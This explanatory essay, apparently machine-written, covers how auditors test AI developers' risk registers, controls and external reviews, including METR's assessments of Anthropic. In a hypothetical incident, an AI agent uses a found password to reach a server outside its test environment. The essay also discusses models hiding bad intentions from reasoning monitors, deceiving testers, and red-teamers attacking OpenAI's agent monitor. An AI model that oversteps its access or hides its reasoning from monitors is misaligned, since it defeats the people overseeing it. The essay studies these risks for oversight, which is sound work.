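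The auditor can check whether a risk's owner has real authority by tracing the owner's last few requests. Suppose the register lists the head of information security as the owner of weight theft, but the head of research refused two of their three requests for money to protect the training cluster. The head of research is making the decisions about weight theft, so the developer should either name the head of research as the owner or give the head of information security a budget.

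A risk's rating can fall for good reasons without a new test of its controls, such as a group of attackers disbanding. The auditor only needs to see what changed. In 2015, the risk office at Equifax's subsidiary rated the supplier risk as below the company's risk appetite but marked the controls for that risk "not assessed". The board didn't approve a risk appetite statement until September 2016, and the FCA could not tell how the office had reached its conclusion.

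Accepting a risk means deciding to tolerate it, and most companies reserve that decision for senior people when the risk is high. Suppose only the board can accept a residual score of 10 or more, but a product manager has accepted a 12 to meet a launch date. The acceptance is invalid, and the auditor should send the risk to the board. A manager can also avoid the limit by splitting one large risk into several entries with lower scores and accepting each of them. The auditor can look for this by grouping entries with the same cause or consequence.

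Using one control for many risks is often sensible, but if that control fails, many ratings become wrong. If the incident response team appears in nine entries and fails a drill, the owners of all nine should reconsider their ratings. Capacity matters too, because a team of six that can handle one serious incident at a time may not be enough if thieves steal a model and use it in an attack the same week.

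A test of the lock on a data centre door remains valid after a new model arrives. A test of a classifier may not, because the new model could easily change the classifier's success rate. Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep verifying safeguards throughout a model's life, so the auditor should compare the date of each test with the dates of new models and new attacks.

### Forty well-kept entries

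A board often sees a summary of the register instead of the entries. Suppose a developer's register lists 40 risks, each with an owner who has completed every review on time. The summary would show 100% for both ownership and reviews, even if many of the controls did not work.

The 40 entries contain 120 controls, three for each risk. Staff tested 30 of them during the year, and 24 passed. A manager could truthfully report a pass rate of 80% (24 out of 30), but the board would learn more from the full breakdown:

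| Result | Controls | Share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and passed | 24 | 20% |
| Tested and failed | 6 | 5% |
| Not tested | 90 | 75% |

The developer has shown that 24 of its 120 controls (20%) work. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on how many of the 90 untested controls work. If staff had chosen the 30 tested controls at random, the board could reasonably estimate that about 80% of all the controls work, give or take roughly 12 percentage points.

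If each control serves only one risk, the 24 working controls cover at most 24 of the 40 risks, so at least 16 risks have no control that anyone has shown to work. If 10 of the 24 passes came from tests of safeguards on an older model, the developer has current evidence for only 14 controls, or 12%.

The developer doesn't have to test all 120 controls every year. Its ten most serious risks have 30 controls between them, so the same number of tests could have covered every control on those risks.

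### When controls fail together

Controls that pass their individual tests can still fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will attempt to steal a model's weights this year in a way that would succeed if nothing stopped them. The developer has three controls, and each stops 90% of attempts. If the controls work independently, an attempt has a one in ten chance of getting past each one, and the risk of a successful theft is:

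10% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01%

But suppose all three controls depend on the same login system, and there is a 5% chance that this system will have failed when the attempt comes. If it has failed, none of the controls works. If it hasn't, they work independently as before. The risk is then:

10% × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.51%

That is about fifty times higher, even though each control, tested while the login system is working, still stops 90% of attempts. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failure, so improving the individual controls hardly helps:

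| What the developer does | Risk if the controls are independent | Risk with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the three controls as they are | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Adds a fourth control on the same login system, which also stops 90% | 0.001% | 0.50% |
| Improves all three controls so that each stops 99% | 0.00001% | 0.50% |
| Reduces the chance of the shared failure from 5% to 1% | Not applicable | 0.11% |

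To find weaknesses that controls share, the auditor can list what each control depends on. The list should include the accounts that can switch it off, the logs it reads, the people who respond to it and any AI model it uses. If a developer uses the same model to screen requests and to review conversations afterwards, a prompt that gets past the screening may get past the review too. Poor management can also weaken several controls at once. Equifax's mailing list, scanner and certificate failed in different ways, but the unclear lines of authority that the House Oversight Committee criticised may have contributed to all three failures.

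The auditor can then test the controls together. In a copy of the system, an engineer could switch off the login service and record which controls stop working. The security team could also make 1,000 simulated attempts over a year. If the controls are independent, about one attempt should get past all three. If 50 do, mostly on the same few days, the controls have a common weakness.

The chance of a shared failure is hard to estimate. Outage records are a start, since a login system that was down for 18 days last year was unavailable about 5% of the time. But that figure applies only to attempts that come at random. An attacker can wait for an outage or cause one, and might need only one administrator's password to switch off all three controls. Until the developer can rule that out, a cautious auditor would count the three as one control, which would leave a risk of 1%.

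## Whether registers and audits reduce risk or only the perception of it

Equifax's British subsidiary kept a risk register for years while its parent left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Protecting the data was a separate job from keeping the register, and it did not get done. Researchers who study organisations have tried to explain how a company can record risks and leave them unaddressed for years without anybody lying.

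### Checking the checkers

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their policies, committees and departments because outsiders expect them to. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it win funding and official approval. But the expected structure may not suit the practical work, so organisations keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work closely, a practice known as decoupling. This can be useful because it lets people keep doing sensible work under rules that don't fit.

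California requires the largest frontier AI developers to have a safety framework, so they will have one whether or not their engineers find it useful. An auditor can check whether a risk register is decoupled from the company's actual work by comparing the dates of edits with the dates of reviews and incidents. Suppose staff edited the register 200 times last year, 170 of those edits came in the weeks before quarterly reviews, and only 2 of the year's 25 incidents led to an edit. That pattern would mean staff update the register mainly to prepare for reviews rather than in response to incidents.

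Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors can miss a safeguard that doesn't work. They can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its system for checking itself. At an AI developer, an engineer might confirm every quarter that the alarm protecting the model weights is switched on. The risk team checks that the engineer has confirmed it, and internal audit checks that the risk team has checked. All three could keep perfect records for a year without anyone setting off the alarm to see if it works. Auditors often have no practical alternative to checking the system, but someone still has to test the alarm.

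Power also thinks that people use risk management to protect themselves. In a 2004 lecture, *The risk management of everything*, Power warned that this growing defensive use could itself pose serious risks to society. In *Artefacts of risk management*, a 2016 essay in the magazine Risk&Regulation, Power places risk registers on the boundary between managing a risk and accounting for it afterwards. Many studies suggest that people put as much effort into building a defensible audit trail as into managing the risk, which may increase the overall danger. For example, an engineer who doubts that an alarm is reliable might leave that doubt out of the register because an investigator could read it later.

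### Work that demonstrates safety

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan distinguish activities whose main purpose is to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may prevent injuries but also serves other purposes, such as satisfying a client or regulator.

They divide safety work into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their paper, summarises. The examples from an AI developer are invented:

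| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that the organisation values and achieves safety | The chief executive tells staff that safety comes first |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | The company publishes a risk report |
| Administrative | Setting and following rules | A risk owner completes the quarterly review |
| Physical | Changing the work environment | Engineers remove the ability to store model weights on workstations |

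The blog's objection is that safety means helping people tackle risk, which none of the four kinds describes. The overlap between the kinds is a more practical difficulty. For example, a company that has to prove to a regulator that its weights are secure may have to secure them first.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals and found that they concentrated on the first three kinds. They had difficulty making physical changes within their organisations, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. They often couldn't say what their own tasks were meant to achieve. An auditor could ask a developer's risk team what would go wrong if it stopped each of its regular tasks. If nobody can say what would go wrong without a monthly report that takes three days to write, the team might do better to spend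 those days testing controls.

Some documents must be in place before work can begin. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call these "enabling devices". A safety plan that a contract requires before building starts is one, and so is a risk assessment that an AI developer must finish before it releases a model. People may come to believe the risk is under control because the document exists. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that writing an assumption down makes it look more real, and that a document can satisfy the need to solve a problem without anyone solving it. Eventually staff may manage the document instead of the risk. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens.

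Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe historical cases in which safety activities gave people confidence that the evidence did not justify. The problem is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a board is 80% confident that a control works. A risk owner signs off 98% of controls that work and 95% of those that don't. After a sign-off, the board should still be only about 80% confident:

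0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 80.5%

Suppose working controls pass an attack test 90% of the time and broken ones pass 20% of the time. If the board was about 80% confident that a control worked, a pass should raise its confidence to about 95%. The test and the owner's sign-off both produce a dated, signed record, but the sign-off is almost no evidence that the control works, because the owner would probably have signed even if it were broken.

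### Mistaking the register for the risks

Drummond's (2011) paper on management information systems (MIS), *MIS and Illusions of Control*, applies a similar criticism to risk registers. A register represents only part of an organisation's situation, and managers can mistake that part for the whole. Diligent use of a register should in theory almost eliminate unpleasant surprises, but Drummond argues that in practice it may give managers an illusion of control.

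Before the 2008 financial crisis, risk measurement gave only a partial picture. Power recounts in the 2016 essay that regulators and banks worked hard to measure whether each bank was sound, assuming that sound banks would add up to a sound system. They paid much less attention to the banks' dependence on borrowing from each other. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Power concludes that enterprise risk management, which is supposed to cover all of an organisation's risks together, offers security that is at best limited to certain circumstances and at worst illusory.

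Managers also tend to leave out what they can't measure. *Bridging the risk gap*, a report from Cranfield University, calls this the "Lure of the Measurable" and finds that it caused managers to ignore, on average, 18% of the remaining key risks linked to a critical event. An AI developer has more numbers on blocked requests than on deception by its models, so its register could easily have the same bias.

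Drummond's article drew replies in the same issue of the journal. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defended registers as an effective tool, while Budzier (2011), in *The Risk of Risk Registers*, emphasized the discussion around a register rather than the tool. Liu's distinction is useful to an auditor because better entries and tests should fix poor implementation, but if people trust any well-kept register too much, better entries could strengthen the illusion. To find out which problem applies, a developer can ask directors before and after they read the register how likely each control is to work, and then test the controls. If reading the register makes directors more confident but no more accurate, they are trusting it too much.

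### What the studies measured

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether internal audit reduces risk. The study matched audited business units with unaudited units in the same company and asked the heads of both how risk and performance had changed. Heads of audited units reported a greater decline in risk and a greater improvement in performance. Because the units belonged to the same company, company-wide factors such as a new chief executive or a good year can't explain the difference.

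But the study measured managers' opinions. A manager may report less risk because the auditors got a dangerous fault fixed, or because their visit was reassuring. A good audit can even raise perceived risk at first. If auditors discover that the alarm on the model weights has been off for months, the head of security should become more worried, although the company is no less safe than before. The study also found larger reductions in reported risk at companies whose internal audit function had been through a quality review. Better audits may reduce risk more, or managers may find a reviewed function more convincing.

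*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) examined management misconduct, an outcome that doesn't depend on managers' opinions of risk. Companies with better internal audit functions were less likely to have misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Researchers can count only the misconduct that comes to light, and good auditors might expose more of it, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. But honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors, so the auditors may not be the reason for the lower rate of misconduct. The banking studies of risk committees have the same weakness.

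Deterring misconduct is also a different task from preventing an AI catastrophe. Fear of getting caught may deter an executive who knows that falsifying the accounts is wrong, but it can't deter a team from overlooking a model's ability to deceive its testers, because the team doesn't realize it is missing anything.

*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what audits could have done differently. It identified nine kinds of failure. Among them, auditors misjudged how serious threats were, did too little about known problems that were getting worse, left people confused about what an audit was for, and focused more on paperwork than on operations. Some audits "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

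These findings can help in designing an audit, but they cannot show how often audits fail. The sample contains only accidents, so an audit that prevented one could not appear in it. The investigators also knew which threat had mattered, while the auditors had to pick it out from many others beforehand.

Repeated reviews can also leave the cause of a problem in place. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) examines the British army's Ajax armoured vehicle, whose noise and vibration had injured soldiers during trials. The same pattern of failure recurred in November 2025, after several reviews and resets. The study attributes this to how the programme handled evidence, including suppressing feedback and giving too little weight to users' experience. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it trusted benchmark results over complaints from engineers who work with a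 model every day. This is one case, chosen because it went wrong, so it shows only that such failures are possible.

### Why the data contain so few catastrophes

None of these studies shows whether internal audit makes rare catastrophes less likely, and a larger study of the same kind would not help much. Suppose each AI developer without internal audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a good audit function halves it. If 20 developers operate for ten years, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is:

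- without internal audit, 0.999^200 = 82%
- with internal audit, 0.9995^200 = 90%

Ten years without a serious incident would therefore be very little evidence that auditing works. Researchers would need about 45,000 combined years of operation by developers with internal audit, and another 45,000 by developers without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

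Control failures are common enough to study. A developer with 20 similar teams could have internal auditors examine 10 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, testers who didn't know which teams had been audited would attack the controls of all 20. If the audited teams' controls failed much less often, the audits probably improved them. The developer would no longer have to rely on managers' opinions about whether audits work, but it would still have to argue that better controls make a catastrophe less likely.

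### The case for keeping a register

Power does not want to debunk risk management, and cites the surgeon Atul Gawande's argument that well-designed checklists save lives. Pilots and surgeons use a checklist during the dangerous work, so they can catch a missed step in time. A risk register is usually further from the work, but a developer can bring it closer, for example by requiring engineers to open the relevant entry before switching off a safeguard.

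A register also makes omissions visible. Because British officials had written down the pandemics they planned for, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could show that they had prepared for the wrong one. Without that record, they could have said afterwards that they had considered every possibility. If an entry has a named owner and a deadline, an auditor can ask that person why the work is late. When the owner leaves, their successor can check the register to see which control was supposed to stop a theft and why somebody thought it would.

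In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, which covers security and misuse. Holden Karnofsky, who advises on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, worked on the report. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account published in February 2026, he recalls that gathering information from many sources for the report made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. He also recalls that when staff later considered weakening a classifier, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes a specific way a written record can discourage people from increasing a risk.

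Having no register would probably be worse, given these benefits, although nobody has tested this at an AI developer. But the benefits are mostly in finding and understanding problems. *Problems in dealing with problems*, a study of 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020, divides correcting a problem into detecting it, appreciating what it means, and acting to prevent harm. A register can help people detect and understand a problem and remind them to act, but someone still has to do the work. An auditor could check whether this happens by picking 20 entries and asking what anyone did differently because of each one. If the answer is "nothing" for 17 of them, the register is mainly storing information about risks.

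### When a high rating is expensive

The people who rate a risk are often affected by the rating, which can give them a reason to rate it too low. A manager who gives a risk a high rating may face more meetings, a delayed launch and questions from the board. Sometimes people have a reason to rate a risk too high, such as when a security team wants a bigger budget, but at a frontier developer the most serious consequence of a high rating could be a pause in development.

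Anthropic used to have a policy of this kind. According to GovAI, its earlier framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet them. By 2025, Karnofsky was worried about two of the thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for AI that does AI research. Staff generally understood that crossing either would require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

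Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky had campaigned for about a year to change the policy and so had a reason to stress its faults, but the account is first-hand and unflattering to the company.

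Pressure like this can affect a rating without anyone faking a result. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that each of five defensible analyses of its test results has a 50% chance of putting it below. If the analyses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.5^5). Staff who try analyses until one is reassuring will almost always clear the model, and can honestly defend the method they used. Real analyses share data, so the true figure would be lower, but the bias would remain.

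An auditor can check whether staff chose the method before they saw the results, and ask for every analysis they ran. The auditor can also ask outside experts to rate the same evidence without telling them where the threshold is. If the experts' ratings match the staff's for most models but are higher for those the staff rated just below the threshold, pressure to keep ratings under it is a likely explanation.

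In February 2026, Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause unilaterally whenever it could not keep risks low. The old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. The company now publishes reports on the current level of risk and a roadmap of safety goals it considers achievable. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when a conclusion doesn't trigger such drastic consequences.

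That was only one of the reasons for the change. Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone would do little good while competitors continued, and that years could pass between being unable to show that a risk is low and having convincing evidence that it is high. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a Time interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

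Staff have a strong reason to avoid giving a high risk rating if it would force the company to stop. If a high rating doesn't require any action, they can be more candid, but the company can publish an alarming report and carry on as before, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Staff would also still have a reason to rate risks low, because an alarming report could frighten customers and investors.

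Karnofsky argues that the old policy's influence came mainly from its public goals, not from the threat of a pause. Those goals got many teams to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as resistant to them. But the policy may also have led the company to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, such as limiting how much data can leave its systems, and to neglect many small improvements. A developer could therefore meet its published goals but improve its overall security less than it might have.

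Under the new policy, an auditor has fewer fixed rules to test and more decisions to follow up. Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken a roadmap goal just because it can't meet it. Each time Anthropic does weaken a goal, the auditor can compare the published explanation with internal messages from the weeks before. For each risk that Anthropic rates higher than in its previous report, the auditor can ask what the company then changed.

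## Reporting the result and checking that problems are fixed

By the end of an audit, the auditors have records of failed tests and exceptions, interview notes, and a list of things people refused to show them. They must turn these into an opinion that part-time directors can act on, and later check whether the problems were fixed.

### One finding, from deleted logs to a deadline

The sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, about the company that deleted incident data too soon, could also apply to an AI developer. In a hypothetical case, a developer had eight serious incidents in a year, and the logs for three of them no longer existed when investigators asked for them. In one of those three, an AI agent used a password it had found to reach a server outside its test environment.

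| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The incident response plan requires staff to preserve all records of a serious incident until the investigation closes |
| What happened | In three of eight serious incidents, the logging system deleted the logs before investigators asked for them |
| Cause | The system deletes logs after 30 days, opening an incident ticket doesn't stop it, and investigations often start later than that |
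| Consequence | Nobody can establish what the agent did on the server, or whether the company should have reported the incidents to a regulator |
| Rating | High |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure, who controls the logging system |
| Agreed action | Opening a serious-incident ticket automatically blocks deletion of the related logs; until that works, the on-call engineer blocks it by hand |
| Deadline | 31 January |
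| Retest | The auditors open a test ticket and look for the logs after the normal deletion date |

The agreed action depends on the cause. If the auditors had written only that staff failed to preserve the logs, management would probably have just sent staff a reminder. Keeping logs for 90 days would help, but an investigation that began on day 91 would have the same problem. Keeping all logs indefinitely could breach privacy law if they contain customers' conversations.

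Auditors should rate a finding by what could happen if nobody fixes it, on a scale they defined before the audit. A high rating might mean that a catastrophic risk has no working control, or that the developer could not investigate a serious failure. The auditors should reject any argument from the head of infrastructure that the finding deserves a medium rating because nobody knows of harm from the three incidents, since the deleted logs would have contained the evidence of harm. They should tell the chair of the audit committee about a finding rated high within days, because the system could delete another incident's logs before the final report is ready.

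### Two opinions on the same evidence

The 40-entry register described earlier had an owner for every risk and no late reviews. Staff had tested 30 of its 120 controls, and 24 had passed. An auditor could conclude from this evidence that "the register is maintained in line with policy", but not that "the main risks are controlled".

| | "The register is maintained in line with policy" | "The main risks are controlled" |
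|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Company rules on owners, fields and review dates | The board's limit on residual risk |
| Evidence needed | The entries and their edit histories | Recent tests of the controls on each main risk, and a credible estimate of the risk that remains |
| Evidence available | All of it | Passes for 24 of 120 controls, some from tests on an older model |
| What the auditor can give | Reasonable assurance | No opinion yet |

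A director could easily mistake the first opinion for the second, especially if the report is called "Management of catastrophic risk" and has a green "Satisfactory" on its cover. To prevent this, the auditors can answer both questions on the first page:

> From 1 January to 31 December, staff kept the risk register in line with company policy. We cannot say whether the main risks are controlled, because nobody tested 90 of the 120 controls.

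Auditors should also avoid averaging their findings into one overall grade. If nine controls work but the alarm on the model weights has been off since April, a grade of "mostly satisfactory" would understate the risk of theft. Giving a separate opinion on each main risk would make the report longer but harder to misread.

### Stating what the auditors did not see

Auditors usually express reasonable assurance as a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the two-person approval rule operated effectively from January to June." They usually express limited assurance as a negative statement, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the rule did not operate effectively."

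The fewer cases an auditor checks, the easier it is to report honestly that they found no violations. Suppose staff break the approval rule in 10% of cases. An auditor who checks five random cases has a 59% chance of finding no violation (0.9^5), while one who checks 59 has a 0.2% chance. Both could end up reporting that they found no violations, so the report has to include how many cases the auditor checked and how the auditor chose them.

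The report should also list the evidence the auditors wanted but did not get, why, and which conclusions it affects. For the deleted logs, it is better to write "We cannot say whether the agent did damage, because the logs no longer exist" than to write that the auditors found no evidence of the agent doing damage on the server. The second statement is true, but it would give a director unwarranted reassurance. If missing evidence could reverse a conclusion, the auditors should give no opinion on that point.

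An audit opinion covering January to June does not apply to a model released in July, so the auditors should name the models they covered and tell the board which models the developer has released since.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies rarely publish internal audit reports, so the best public record of a reviewer reporting under restricted access comes from an external reviewer, METR, in its work on Anthropic. Schuett notes that METR sees itself as a research organisation rather than an auditor. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

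In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample test data and written answers from the company.

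METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which people monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for revealing such intentions, it may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An internal auditor who accepts a manager's written confirmation without asking for the evidence could miss a similar honest mistake.

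METR also tried to check the answers by privately interviewing Anthropic employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is too few to expose a company that set out to mislead its reviewers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer model either, and it disclosed both limits.

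Anthropic left some technical details out of the public version, including how it filters training data. METR read the missing passages and judged the redactions reasonable. It also told readers that the only redactions affecting its assessment concerned the computing estimates and the differences between the two models.

METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately on how good the reasoning was, whether the information was adequate and whether METR agreed. It sorted its objections by whether they would change the report's main conclusion. The final review had nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones. METR agreed that the risk was low, but with slightly less confidence because Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad intentions without writing them down.

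Rating the reasoning separately from the conclusion proved useful again the next year, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. A staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk itself could still be low. The report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that readers saw only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

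### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, and had very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part on misaligned models and is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

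For the part on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

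In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so an auditor who checked only for that match would have approved it. The auditor also needs to compare the uncertainty in the internal document with the uncertainty in the public one, preferably before publication. If a figure is 1.97 and could easily be higher, a reader who sees only "not yet 2" will think the company is further from the threshold than it is.

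### Better access, less public evidence

On the same day in November, METR published a broader study of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

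METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The measured speed-up was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Publishing these alternatives lets readers see how much the headline figure depends on METR's choices.

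Readers can check much less of the evidence itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

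METR had far more access than in 2025, but the public could verify less of the result. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not provide the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Bot Mutiny also includes two disclosures that any auditor could copy. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. Knowing these facts helps readers judge the conclusion, though neither proves it wrong.

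### Who may read, change or block a report

The board's audit committee should receive the whole report, including the evidence behind any serious finding. Each risk owner needs the findings they have to act on. Few other people should see the details, because a list of untested controls would be very useful to a thief. Outsiders who hold sensitive evidence can become targets too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

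Staff, regulators and the public may therefore get shorter versions. Each should state that material has been left out and whether it affects the conclusion, as METR's reports on Anthropic do. The auditors should write these versions themselves, because managers who choose what to cut from a report on their own work could change its message through the cuts alone.

Managers should still see a draft, since they may spot factual errors. The auditors can keep every draft and tell the audit committee about any rating that changed after managers commented. Jurkovic and colleagues did something similar in public when they disclosed that Anthropic's comments had led to minor changes in wording and improvements in method, but not to different conclusions.

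Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve safety frameworks they studied contained a promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Without one, a developer can commission a review and publish it only if the result is favourable. Such a promise could follow the terms of METR's November assessment, which allow the company to remove confidential facts and the reviewer to disclose that the company did so and whether the conclusion depends on those facts. However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that assessment, which is very broad. A stronger promise would limit redactions to specified kinds of information and let an independent person settle disputes.

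Even a reviewer working under good terms may hold back criticism. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among evaluators' needs and specifies that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But a reviewer without shares can still depend on the company for permission to do its next review. Laws that require audits, as Illinois's will, only partly reduce this dependence if the developer still chooses the auditor.

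### Combining internal and external assurance

Schuett describes a Combined Assurance Framework, under which a company coordinates the work of its internal and external assurance providers. The chief audit executive can draw up a table with a row for each main risk and a column for each provider. Each cell records what the provider tested, when, and how much assurance it gave. The board can then see where teams have duplicated work and which risks nobody has tested.

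A frontier developer's table would probably have many empty cells. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance was mostly limited to narrow technical questions, such as whether a model could deceive its testers. They found little evidence that it covered governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Internal auditors could start with these areas and leave the most specialised model tests to outsiders.

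Outsiders are getting more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Internal auditors can also finish work that outsiders cannot. They could carry out the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment and give the result to the board without any figures leaving the company. They could also read the redacted evidence on the directors' behalf and track whether management acted on the outsiders' recommendations. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because a claim to have found nothing worrying is only as reliable as the search behind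 it. An internal auditor could check six months later whether the incident records had improved.

Agreement between two assurance providers is weaker evidence when both relied on the same source. If an outside reviewer and the internal auditors both use the same unverified estimate from the research team, a mistake in that estimate makes both wrong. The assurance table should therefore show where each provider got its evidence.

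### Closing a finding

Suppose the head of infrastructure reports on 31 January that new incident tickets now block the deletion of logs. The auditors should record the action as "reported complete" and leave the finding open. They should then open a test ticket and wait until the normal 30-day deletion date has passed. If the logs are still there in early March, both on this system and on the others where agents run, the auditors can close the finding.

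Waiting for real incidents would take much longer. Before the fix, logs survived in five of eight incidents. If the fix did nothing and that rate held, the logs would still have a 39% chance of surviving both of the next two incidents (0.625^2). It would take seven successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%, almost a year's worth of incidents at this developer.

The retest should differ from the original test, as with the reworded prompts for the classifier. For example, the auditors could open a ticket for a contractor's system, or check whether an AI agent has permission to delete its own logs despite the block.

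In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced that it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI may well have fixed them, but its board should treat them as open until someone independent of the engineers has repeated the attacks and tried variations.

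Management may decide to accept a risk instead of fixing it. The auditors should then check that the person who accepted it had the authority, and keep the finding on the board's list as "accepted". If they mark it as closed, a later board may assume that somebody solved the problem.

### Measures for the board

A board can follow progress with three figures, but managers can improve each of them without fixing anything.

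| Measure | How managers can game it | What the auditors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings past their deadline | Extend the deadline, or argue the rating down | Count from the original deadline and list every change of rating |
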